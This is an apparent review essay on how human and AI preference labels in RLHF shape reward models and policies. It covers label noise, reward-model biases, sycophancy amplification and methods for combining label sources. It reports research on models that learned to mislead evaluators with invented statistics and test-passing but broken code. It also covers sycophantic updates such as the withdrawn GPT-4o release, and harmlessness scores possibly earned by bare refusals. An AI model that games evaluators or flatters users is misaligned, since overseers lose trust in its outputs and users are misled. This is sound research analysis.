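*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) used real human disagreement from a public dataset of summary comparisons, many of them judged by several people. On one pair about planning a road trip, 22 people split evenly, while on another all 22 made the same choice. Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each and trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each. The table shows how closely each model's scores tracked expert ratings of other summaries, where 1 means the rankings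 match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Even mix of agreement levels | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Training on low-agreement pairs clearly gave the worst results, as expected, since the label on an evenly split pair is close to random. The mixed set gave the highest accuracy on held-out comparisons and the best summaries from a small policy, and Gooding and Mansoor conclude that a mix of agreement levels is best. But the mixed set did poorly on factual consistency, and the random sample had the highest average across the four qualities. The safer conclusion is that developers should avoid training mostly on low-agreement pairs, and that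 keeping only high-agreement pairs has no clear advantage.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly swapped up to half the labels in Anthropic's crowd-worker data. For a model with 86 million parameters, swapping 16% of the labels halved the average score difference between the better and worse response. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this took 33%. The formula above predicts halving at 25% for close pairs, so it gets the size of the effect about right.

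Random errors had one effect that the formula doesn't predict. As Wu swapped more labels, the correlation between the smaller model's scores and length rose from 0.16 to 0.39, although the comparison is rough because the two figures use different types of correlation. When half the labels are swapped, they contain no information about length or anything else. The preference must have come from the network itself, and it became more visible as the labels became less informative.

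Wu also swapped the labels on 30% of pairs, selected by score difference. Swapping the pairs with the smallest differences nearly destroyed what the reward models learned, while swapping those with the largest differences left it mostly intact. Wu argues that close pairs drive the learning, but the result is hard to reconcile with the Bradley–Terry loss. If quality differences follow a bell curve and the model learns a single scale, swapping the clearest 30% of pairs should make it score worse responses higher, and swapping the closest 30% should have little effect. Real reward models are more complicated, but someone should repeat this result before developers rely on it.

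### How a preference for agreement grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a policy more likely to agree with a user who is wrong. Divide the starting model's possible replies into those that agree with the user and those that correct them. For each group, let m be the average of exp(r/β), where r is the reward. In the ideal policy,

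new odds of agreeing = old odds of agreeing × m(agreeing) / m(correcting)

Agreement becomes more common if m is larger for the agreeing replies than for the others. When β is large, the group with the higher average reward has the larger m. When β is small, a few very high-scoring replies can determine which group has the larger m.

The same reward model can reduce sycophancy under light training and increase it under heavy training. For example, suppose every correction scores 0.3, while 90% of agreeing replies score 0 and the other 10% score 0.8. The average reward is 0.3 for corrections and only 0.08 for agreement. Under light training (β = 1), the odds of agreeing fall by about a sixth. Under heavy training (β = 0.1), they rise 15-fold, because the policy concentrates on the agreeing replies that score 0.8.

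The formula also implies that training changes little if the starting model almost never agrees with a false claim, because only replies that the model already sometimes writes can become common.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward back to the labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, agreeing replies receive a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when the average log-odds of labellers preferring agreement to correction is positive. A few strong preferences for correction can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. For example, if labellers favour agreement by 55 to 45 on nine pairs but correction by 95 to 5 on the tenth, the average is slightly negative.

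To test how often public reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-N selection increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

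The reward models scored the correction higher on most prompts, so optimising against them would help on those prompts. The best-of-N result is close to guaranteed, since selecting for a high score favours whichever group scores higher. The experiment did not vary the labels, so only the proof supports the link from labellers to reward.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when people label replies to their own prompts, because people who hold a misconception may reward a reply that agrees with it. They did not test this, but it fits the strong preference for agreement among Chatbot Arena's voters, who judge replies to their own messages.

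### Biases in current reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four recent open reward models and an older one from OpenAssistant. They found questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a user's suggestion to the prompt and checked whether the model's scores favoured the suggestion.

| Reward model | Sides with a user who is wrong | Sides with a user who is right |
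|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | nearly 100% |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

Even the best model changed its top-ranked answer about a quarter of the time. The AllenAI model almost always favoured the user's answer when the user was right, but this is less impressive because it also often did so when the user was wrong.

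All five models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The models also scored a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one, the opposite of what a developer would want.

The old bias towards length has partly reversed. The researchers compared an incorrect solution to a school maths problem with a correct solution of similar length, and then with a correct one padded to more than twice as many words. The OpenAssistant model was much more likely to choose the correct solution when it was padded. Several newer models were less likely to choose it when it was padded, so they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have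 overcorrected.

Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining the models. They compared each network's internal activity on, for example, hedged and plain answers, took the average difference as a direction, and subtracted that direction before the network calculated its score. This reduced the biases about length and hedging and, in three of the models, a preference for answers in particular positions. It failed for sycophancy, where reducing agreement with mistaken users also reduced agreement with users who were right, or caused other problems. Fein and colleagues did not trace the biases to particular labels, so base models and training methods may also have contributed.

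### When a correction causes another bias

Removing one bias can strengthen another, because features of good and bad responses tend to occur together. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and subtracted a per-token penalty from each response's reward. They repeated each setting four times.

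| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but it also made the policy more confident and much less accurate. The policy's stated confidence also predicted its accuracy less well. Training without the penalty had not changed confidence or trivia accuracy, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause these problems. The penalty did not change scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test, so a developer who checked only that test and response length would have considered the penalty a success.

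Lamparth and colleagues argue that the pressure moved from length to confidence. Hedging takes up words, and reward models already score it lower, so it is an obvious thing to cut. But the rise in confidence was small compared with the fall in accuracy. Shorter answers may also have left less room to work out or qualify a response, which would reduce accuracy even if the reward model didn't favour confidence. The experiment shows that the penalty caused damage elsewhere but doesn't fully establish how.

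Sycophancy did not change measurably in the training experiment, although a penalty on length might favour it. The researchers examined 14,375 chatbot replies to Reddit users who were at fault in a dispute, and the replies that took the user's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

A correction can also look complete only because of how researchers measure it. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method that adjusts rewards for length. Across all responses, the average correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, all four recent reward models favoured shorter ones after the adjustment, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original. The same-prompt result matters more because a policy chooses between responses to the same prompt.

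### A written rule and a learned weight

An ordinary reward model gives only a total score, which hides what it rewards. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built one that shows its reasons. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 rubric items, each describing one behaviour, and used 89 of them in their experiments. An AI judge scored candidate responses on every item and also ranked them under the constitution. A linear model then found the item weights that best predicted the rankings:

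reward = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + w₈₉ × score₈₉

The constitution discourages sycophancy, so the sycophancy item should have had a negative weight. The weight was negative with GPT-OSS 20B as the judge, close to zero with Qwen3 14B, and positive with Gemma 3 12B. Gemma's rankings therefore rewarded behaviour that its instructions discouraged. This doesn't prove that Gemma's rankings favoured flattery itself, because the 89 items overlap and the weight may partly reflect a related trait, such as warmth. Either way, a policy trained on the total score would earn a higher score for sycophancy.

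Because the weight was visible, the researchers could replace it with a penalty. They then asked the resulting policies to rate the same text twice, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. Stronger penalties brought the two ratings closer together for all three models, even on kinds of text absent from training. The researchers got similar results when they refitted the weights so that no undesirable behaviour could have a positive one. This safeguard is simple but works only for behaviours that someone has listed and that the judge can recognise.

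The same study directly tested how a systematic error in preference labels affects a policy. The researchers had a model choose which of two jobs to recommend to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. They then altered a growing share of the preference labels to favour the stereotypical choice. Policies trained with ordinary reward models made more stereotypical recommendations as the share rose. The bias also spread to film recommendations, which were not part of the altered data.

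Policies trained with the rubric hardly changed. The rubric could record that a response treated men and women differently but not which of them it favoured, so the linear model had almost no way to learn the stereotype. For the same reason, it would also fail to learn a good preference that the rubric had left out. These policies also learned by imitating the highest-scoring response from a fixed set, which gives a policy fewer chances to exploit a flawed reward than reinforcement learning does.

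### Test scores computed on flawed labels

Developers usually test a reward model by how often it agrees with a set of test labels. Random errors in those labels narrow the gaps between models' scores but usually leave the better model ahead, while systematic errors can make the worse model score higher.

In the earlier example, a poem is worse by 0.5 but gets a bonus of 1 for rhyming. On pairs like this, the labels favour the worse poem 62% of the time. A reward model that has learned the bonus therefore agrees with 62% of these labels, while one that judges quality perfectly agrees with only 38%. If such pairs make up a fifth of the test and the two models do equally well on the rest, the biased model scores almost five points higher overall. This problem arises when the test pairs come from the same source as the training data, as they commonly do.

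Accuracy also hides the effect of random errors in training. In Wu's experiment, swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. As the earlier arithmetic shows, random errors mostly don't change that, but they shrink the score differences that drive policy training. A rising reward doesn't show that the reward model is reliable either. In Wu's best-of-N test, a reward model trained with half its labels swapped chose no better than chance, yet the score of its chosen response rose with the number of candidates. That would happen with any scores, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of two.

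Large errors can go unnoticed for a long time. Wu cites a scoring bug in the widely used UltraFeedback dataset that people found only by inspecting the data by hand, months after its release. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half the examples.

Better labels would solve only part of the problem, because tests can miss a reward model's biases. When Fein and colleagues removed biases from their reward models, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed between 69.3% and 70.1%, compared with 70.1% before, so the score barely reflected either the biases or their removal. Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general limit by constructing four cases in which a bias correction produces identical results on a fixed set of test responses, even if the tester knows the true quality of each one. The correction works without side effects, works but shifts another bias, replaces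 one bias with another, or makes the policy worse, depending on the model that training starts from. The test can't distinguish these cases because the trained policy writes responses unlike those in the test.

They recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-N selection or a short training run, with at least two different starting models, and measuring the accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting text. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting bias, and none reported enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted to another feature. Twelve found that the policy improved but did not check the other features. Even the full procedure can only rule out side effects that researchers choose to measure.

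## How do models trained on human and AI labels behave differently?

Policies trained on human labels and on AI labels often behave similarly. The best-supported difference is that one policy trained on AI labels was less likely to give harmful replies. Training can also make a policy's answers more convincing to the people who check them without making the answers better, but the cause seems to be a flawed reward, which could come from either kind of label.

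### The first direct comparison

To isolate the effect of the labels, researchers need two policies that differ only in who labelled their training data. Lee and colleagues came close to this in 2023, when they trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless ones. For each task, they trained one reward model on existing human labels and another on labels that a much larger PaLM 2 model gave to the same pairs of responses.

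People evaluated the results. They ranked the summaries and the helpful replies, and marked each reply in the harmlessness test as harmless or harmful.

| Human evaluators' verdict | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summary better than the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful reply better than the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Reply harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

When evaluators directly compared the policy trained on AI labels with the one trained on human labels, they preferred the former 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpfulness. Only the difference in harmlessness was statistically significant.

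Policies trained on either kind of label also wrote longer summaries. Summaries averaged 161 characters with human labels and 164 with AI labels, up from 132 for the starting model. Lee and colleagues estimated how often each policy would have won with summaries of the same length as the starting model's. The win rates fell to 61% for human labels and 59% for AI labels, so length may account for more than half of each policy's lead. This estimate is rough because longer summaries may also be more complete.

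In Lee and colleagues' harmlessness evaluation, evaluators marked only whether a reply was harmful, so a policy that declined every request would have scored 100%. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a survey, describes a 2024 study by Li and others in which training on AI labels made a model more harmless but sometimes less correct. Some of the 12-point advantage in Lee and colleagues' study could also have come with a loss of correctness.

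The study also changed slightly more than the source of the labels, since the AI labels were probabilities and the human labels recorded only which response won. To pick the final version of each policy, the researchers shortlisted four versions with high rewards, had a language model compare them with the starting model, and read about a dozen responses themselves. The two policies may have ended up more alike because the same AI judge helped choose both.

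Lee and colleagues read the summaries and noticed that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details. One summary gave the writer's age as 20, which the original post never mentioned. The policy trained on AI labels sometimes wrote less fluently, with run-on sentences or a closing question that the post had not asked. But when people ranked 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence without knowing which policy wrote which, the scores did not differ significantly, so these patterns are only impressions.

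The reward models differed more than the policies did. On held-out human preferences, reward models trained on AI labels were less accurate than those trained on human labels, by 5 percentage points for summaries, 8 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness. Yet the policies trained with them did about as well on summaries and helpfulness, and better on harmlessness. Similarly, of two prompts compared for the AI judge, the one that produced the less accurate reward model (74.2% against 77.9%) produced the better policy. A reward model's accuracy on human labels is therefore a poor guide to how people will rate the policy.

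### Later comparisons rely on AI judges

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to train policies on the same response pairs, labelled either by people or by GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared each policy's responses with the starting model's. On Anthropic's crowd-worker data, the policy trained on human labels won 55.7% of the time, while the one trained on GPT-4o's labels won 49.2%, which is no improvement over the starting model. On Reddit summaries, the win rates were almost equal, at 60.2% and 59.2%.

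An AI judge with preferences similar to GPT-4o's would have favoured the policy trained on GPT-4o's labels, so shared preferences are unlikely to explain why the policy trained on human labels did better. The result still conflicts with Lee and colleagues' finding on helpfulness, which was based on part of the same crowd-worker data. Differences in the two studies' training methods, labellers or evaluators could explain the conflict.

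He et al. reported much better results for AI labels. They compared two policies trained with DPO. One learned from a fixed set of human-labelled pairs, while the other learned from new responses that it wrote during training and Qwen2 72B chose between. GPT-4 Turbo compared each policy's responses with the starting model's.

| Task | Human labels, fixed pairs | AI labels, new pairs |
|---|---|---|
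| Summaries | 67% | 78% |
| Helpfulness | 81% | 90% |
| Harmlessness | 78% | 84% |

The second policy also got feedback on its own latest responses, so these figures don't show that the AI's choices were better. Human labels might have worked as well if people had judged those new responses, though this would have been slow and expensive. AI judges can label continuously, which is an advantage separate from the quality of their labels.

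On helpfulness, the policy trained on AI labels also wrote much longer replies, averaging 654 characters compared with 275 for the policy trained on human labels. This could reflect an AI judge's bias toward longer replies, but the training method also had a large effect. When the same judge scored responses instead of choosing between them, other training methods produced averages from 185 to 502 characters.

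On harmlessness, by contrast, training on AI labels produced shorter replies than training on human labels, averaging 45 characters rather than 115. A 45-character reply can hold little more than a brief refusal, yet GPT-4 Turbo usually preferred these replies to the starting model's. A high harmlessness score from an AI judge may therefore be weak evidence that the policy handles sensitive questions well.

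### Better labels or better answers?

Some of the gains credited to AI labels came from a poor starting point. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) points out that popular public datasets used GPT-3.5 to write the answers that models imitate before preference training, but used the stronger GPT-4 to label preferences.

In one study, researchers first trained several open models on GPT-3.5's answers and then used DPO with labels from GPT-4 or Claude. The labels usually raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points. But models trained to imitate GPT-4's or Claude's answers to the same prompts did as well or better without any preference labels. When the models were first trained on GPT-4's answers instead, adding GPT-4's labels brought little or no improvement.

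The same AI model provided the labels and judged the results, using the same prompt for both. This should have favoured the models trained on its labels, which makes their failure to win more striking. But the models trained by imitation also had an advantage, because they had learned to write like the judge, and AI judges tend to prefer their own writing. Human evaluators might have found a different gap between the two groups.

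Sharma, Keh and colleagues suggest that preference training can only reinforce good responses if the pairs contain some. In a simulation, they set the quality of a weak model's answers at around the 40th percentile and a teacher's at around the 80th. Imitating the teacher worked better than learning from perfectly reliable preferences between the weak model's own answers.

They caution against applying this finding to human labels. People often find it easier to recognise a detailed, well-informed answer than to write one, so human preferences can improve on human examples. A strong model, however, can write such an answer itself, often for less than it costs to read and compare two others.

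This problem affects claims that an open model improved because an AI judge's preferences are good. Unless the researchers also trained the model to imitate the judge's own answers, the judge's labels may have compensated for weak training examples. The problem doesn't undermine the comparison by Lee and colleagues, because both of their policies started from the same model and learned from the same pairs.

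### Habits that come from the response writers

A model can also pick up habits from the models that wrote the responses, even when the labels seem unrelated to those habits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo 3, an open model whose preference training used about 260,000 pairs. For nearly half of the pairs, the developers labelled a response from Qwen3-32B as better than one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, without anyone judging the individual pair. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 chose between responses from a pool of 23 models.

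To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly, then had a simulated user object. After DPO, OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 32% of the time, up from 12%. Training only on the Qwen pairs raised the rate to 35%, while training only on the GPT-judged pairs raised it less than half as much as the full dataset did. When the researchers reversed the labels on the Qwen pairs, the rate fell to 0.6%.

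The training data contained almost no examples of sycophancy. Only 11 conversations had a user correcting a fact, and in those both responses did what the user asked. But Qwen3-32B gives in to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and DPO trains a policy to be more like the writer of the preferred responses and less like the writer of the rejected ones. In 15 experiments with different pairs of writers, the logarithm of the ratio between the writers' sycophancy rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. Training a model only to imitate the preferred responses had less than half the effect of DPO.

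A person labelling the same pairs would presumably also choose the larger model's responses most of the time, because they are better in other ways. Training on human labels could then also make a policy flatter users more, although Blank and colleagues did not test this. A policy may therefore flatter users more after training on AI labels even if the AI judge does not prefer flattery.

The choice of writers had a similar effect on Tülu 3, another open model. Its original preference data, which used a GPT judge and many different writers, slightly reduced sycophancy. Replacing the responses with ones from the two Qwen models more than doubled it. Yang and colleagues had found average sycophancy scores close to zero, between −0.018 and +0.024, in several of the original Tülu 3 preference datasets. These scores are consistent with the original data's small effect, but the OLMo results show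 that training on examples that look neutral doesn't always produce a neutral policy.

### Learning to convince people

Hosking and colleagues found that people miss many errors in confident prose. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training teaches models to exploit such weaknesses. The researchers did not instruct the models to deceive, and they knew the correct answers throughout.

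In the reading task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one that had learned from people's untimed judgements of similar arguments and one that had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. In the second task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote short programs.

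A simulated human check scored the programs during training, because there were too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had typically tried about two simple test cases per program, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests available. The check had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

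Humans judged the final results. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. For the programming task, 10 students had 10 minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Measure | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
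| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of answers actually correct barely changed, but the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points in the reading task and 18 in programming. The last row covers only questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions they got wrong can't explain the rise.

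If the share of correct programs stayed the same, the first two rows also show which answers gained approval. Approving more wrong programs raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while approving more correct ones raises the approval rate but lowers the error rate. The two rates rose by almost the same amount (14.3 and 14.4 points), so nearly all of the extra approvals went to wrong programs. For the task-specific reading reward, the same calculation implies that wrong approvals rose by about 11 points and correct approvals fell by about 5.

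The evaluators were at least as careful after the model's training as before. Readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. In each of the three experiments, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the training, so the increase was not limited to a few gullible people.

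Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, for example supporting one option and then the other. After training, its arguments consistently supported the chosen answer, using convincing but invented statistics or selective quotations. The programming model began to write tangled, hard-to-read code that passed simple tests. In one case, its program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, less than half as many as the earlier model's program. But it passed every test the evaluator thought of, while the earlier program failed the first one.

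Wen and colleagues also trained the models on correct labels, rewarding only right answers in the reading task and only programs that passed every test in the programming task. This time correctness improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. On programming, evaluators' confidence also became a better predictor of whether they were right. On reading, the reward ignored the arguments, which stayed unconvincing and left evaluators unsure, so part of the benefit on that task may have come from worse arguments.

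The experiment compared a flawed reward with a correct one but did not include a policy trained on AI labels. An AI judge that ran only two simple tests would presumably reward the same bad programs. But the best AI judges of 2026 rarely choose the wrong response on JudgeBench, so they may be harder to fool than a person with three minutes to work through a long passage. That would make AI labels safer for questions with definite answers, but it is weak evidence about flattery.

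### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

User ratings contributed to the failure of a GPT-4o update in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable replies. The update also included more recent data and changes to memory. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

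An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, mainly blames too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account reports results from training the model without the ratings, so we don't know how much the ratings contributed. The amplification formula in the previous section shows that even a small bonus for agreement could have had a large effect, but OpenAI has not published the numbers needed to apply it.

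The checks before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but part of the evidence came from the same kind of thumbs-up ratings used in training. Flattery that raises ratings in training will probably raise them in a test as well. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

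### Habits from automated grading

A reward meant to encourage one style can also teach a policy an unrelated habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 was released, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%.

OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but two thirds of the mentions. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, responses that mentioned the creatures received a higher average reward for sounding nerdy than responses to the same tasks that didn't.

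The habit spread to responses without the Nerdy personality, even though that reward never applied to them. OpenAI also found many creature words in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5, and suggests that reusing the models' own responses reinforced the habit. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company added an instruction to its coding assistant against mentioning the creatures.

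This unwanted habit may have come from an AI judge, but OpenAI doesn't say what produced the reward. The grader was almost certainly automated, since people could hardly have scored every response during training. It could have been a prompted AI judge or a reward model trained on human labels.

The known cases in which the grader was definitely an AI judge are less striking. In Constitutional AI, overconfident AI labels pushed policies towards extreme responses until Bai and colleagues limited how confident the labels could be. AI labels may also explain the long replies in He and colleagues' helpfulness test, though the training method clearly contributed.

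### Experiments and inferences

Some claimed differences between human and AI labels are based on comparisons of whole products. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) gave AI agents people's stated preferences and past choices. When the two conflicted, Claude followed the stated preference more often than GPT did. The paper suggests that Anthropic's training on written principles gives more weight to stated goals than OpenAI's training on human feedback. That is possible, but the models differ in many other ways, and Anthropic's original constitutional method also used human labels for helpfulness.

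It is similarly unclear whether AI labels make a model less evasive. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that Constitutional AI produced models that explained their objections to sensitive requests instead of refusing outright. But besides switching to AI labels, Anthropic had changed the instructions and first trained the model on rewritten answers. Crowd workers given the same principles might have rewarded the same behaviour.

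The strongest experimental evidence that label source affects model behaviour is the lower rate of harmful replies in Lee and colleagues' study, where people judged the results. Xu and colleagues also compared the two label sources directly and found that human labels did better on dialogue, but an AI judged the results. Other experiments identify causes that could operate with either kind of label, such as a reward that misses errors or preferred responses written by a sycophantic model. The differences in invented details and fluency are unconfirmed, as is the exact role of user ratings in the GPT-4o update.

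## How can human and AI labels be combined?

The most successful approach so far is for people to label a small set of pairs carefully, then use those labels to guide AI judges on a much larger set. Developers can also use a small human-labelled sample to estimate and subtract an AI judge's bias, or divide the pairs between people and AI. Dividing the pairs has helped little in recent experiments, because it is hard to tell in advance whether people or AI will label a given pair correctly.

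### Guiding AI judges with human examples

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes how the company Skywork AI turned 40 million public preference pairs into a training set of 26 million. Language models had written most of the text, and the original labels varied in quality. The process had five steps:

1. **Verify a small set.** Language models write notes on each pair, including how objective the choice is, what a user would want and how to judge this particular pair. Annotators correct the notes and choose the better response. They have to search the web to check facts, and may consult language models but must make the final decision themselves.
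2. **Train and test.** A reward model learns from AI-labelled pairs, and the researchers test it on the verified ones.
3. **Find similar pairs.** For every verified pair that the reward model gets wrong, a program retrieves eight similar pairs from the unverified pool. It retrieves fewer where the model is right: four if the model gave the correct response a 60% chance, and one if it gave 90%.
4. **Label them with AI.** Several language models judge the retrieved pairs. Each prompt includes up to eight similar pairs with their verified human labels. The program combines repeated answers from each model, then combines the models.
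5. **Filter the rest.** After eight rounds of steps 2 to 4, the researchers train another reward model on the verified labels alone. They keep an existing label if this model agrees with it and so does either the best reward model from the earlier rounds or the AI judges.

Fewer than 20 annotators did the human labelling over about nine months. At the reported rate of 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, they would have labelled roughly 100,000 pairs.

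Human guidance made a large difference to the reward model's average benchmark score, which started at 71.0 on an early version of the data. After eight rounds, the score reached 79.0 with human guidance and 74.2 when AI judges and reward models did the filtering alone. The researchers also reversed the labels on the discarded pairs and added them back. This raised the score to 83.0 with human guidance but only to 74.5 without it, so the human labels seem to have helped the filter recognise which labels were backwards.

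In a one-round experiment, annotators' labels improved the reward model much more when the annotators used AI tools. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the model's score by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had the AI-written notes, and to 3.2 when search and language models were added. The 0.4-point gain could be chance, because each condition used different pairs, and those sets of pairs had produced scores up to 0.6 points apart before the experiment. In a similar test, AI judges without human examples added only 0.1 points.

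The researchers also relabelled the verified pairs in four ways and measured agreement with the verified labels.

| Labelling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| AI with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| AI with human curation and similar examples | 93% | 84% |

The table doesn't show that the combined method is more accurate than people. The verified labels came from people who could use language models, so a method that also combines the two has an advantage. The similar examples may also have inflated its measured accuracy, since they normally come from the verified set and could reveal the answer if that set contains near-copies of the pair being tested. Annotators also discarded pairs they couldn't decide on, which removed some of the hardest cases.

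The finished reward models improved policies. A Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks after training with the best new reward model, compared with 34.4 after training with the better of two earlier ones. But the paper acknowledges that on matters of taste, the method may leave out minority preferences, because annotators followed a guideline for each pair instead of stating their own preference.

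### Correcting for an AI judge's bias

A developer who only needs to know how often people prefer one model to another can correct the AI judge's answer with simple arithmetic. Suppose a judge compares 10,000 pairs of responses and prefers model A's on 70% of them. The judge and people then both label another 500 pairs from the same source. On these, the judge prefers A 68% of the time and people prefer A 61% of the time. The judge seems to favour A by 7 percentage points too much, so

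corrected estimate = 70% − (68% − 61%) = 63%

The estimate is 63% rather than 61% because the judge preferred A less often on those 500 pairs than on the large set, which suggests that A happened to do slightly worse in the small sample. The correction adds 2 points to account for this.

This correction helps only if the judge agrees with people often enough. The 500 human labels alone give an estimate of 61% with a standard error of 2.2 points. If the judge agrees with people on 90% of individual pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If they agree on only 70%, the standard error is about 2.5 points, and the developer would do better to use the human labels alone. The break-even agreement rate in this example is about 77%, and many of the rates in earlier sections are lower. A developer can reduce the problem by adding back only part of the 2-point difference,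 and a smaller part when the judge is less reliable.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* applies the same subtraction to DPO training:

corrected loss = loss with AI labels on the large set − (loss with AI labels on the overlap − loss with human labels on the overlap)

The overlap is the set of pairs that both people and the AI have labelled. Where they chose the same response, the two losses in brackets are equal and cancel, so the correction comes only from the pairs on which they disagreed.

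The method assumes that the overlap resembles the large set. If different models wrote the responses in the two sets, the formula gives more weight to overlap pairs whose responses are typical of the large set. This weighting can't help if some kinds of response almost never appear in the overlap, and it doesn't adjust for differences in prompts between the sets. A developer whose human sample contains no medical questions would learn nothing about the judge's bias on medical answers.

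The corrected DPO loss also keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption. The paper's second method drops it and directly estimates how often people would prefer the policy's responses to the starting model's. This method is slower because the policy has to generate new responses throughout training. The paper proves that it estimates human preferences better than human labels alone, but the proof assumes that the judge's probabilities get ever closer to people's as the data grows, which would not happen if the judge had a lasting bias.

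### Most of the tests used random errors

Most of the experiments simulated AI labels by taking a set of preference labels and flipping 40% of them at random. The researchers then restored the correct labels on a fifth of the pairs to serve as the human sample. In a more realistic test, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters served as the AI judge, and one with 30 billion parameters stood in for the human labellers. Their labels matched on 62% of pairs.

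The table shows how often an AI judge preferred each policy's responses to the reference responses.

| Task and source of errors | Before DPO | Uncorrected | Corrected | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, random flips | 48% | 65% | 79% | 80% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 44% | 55% | 67% | 68% |
| Dialogue, small model's errors | 48% | 72% | 79% | 84% |

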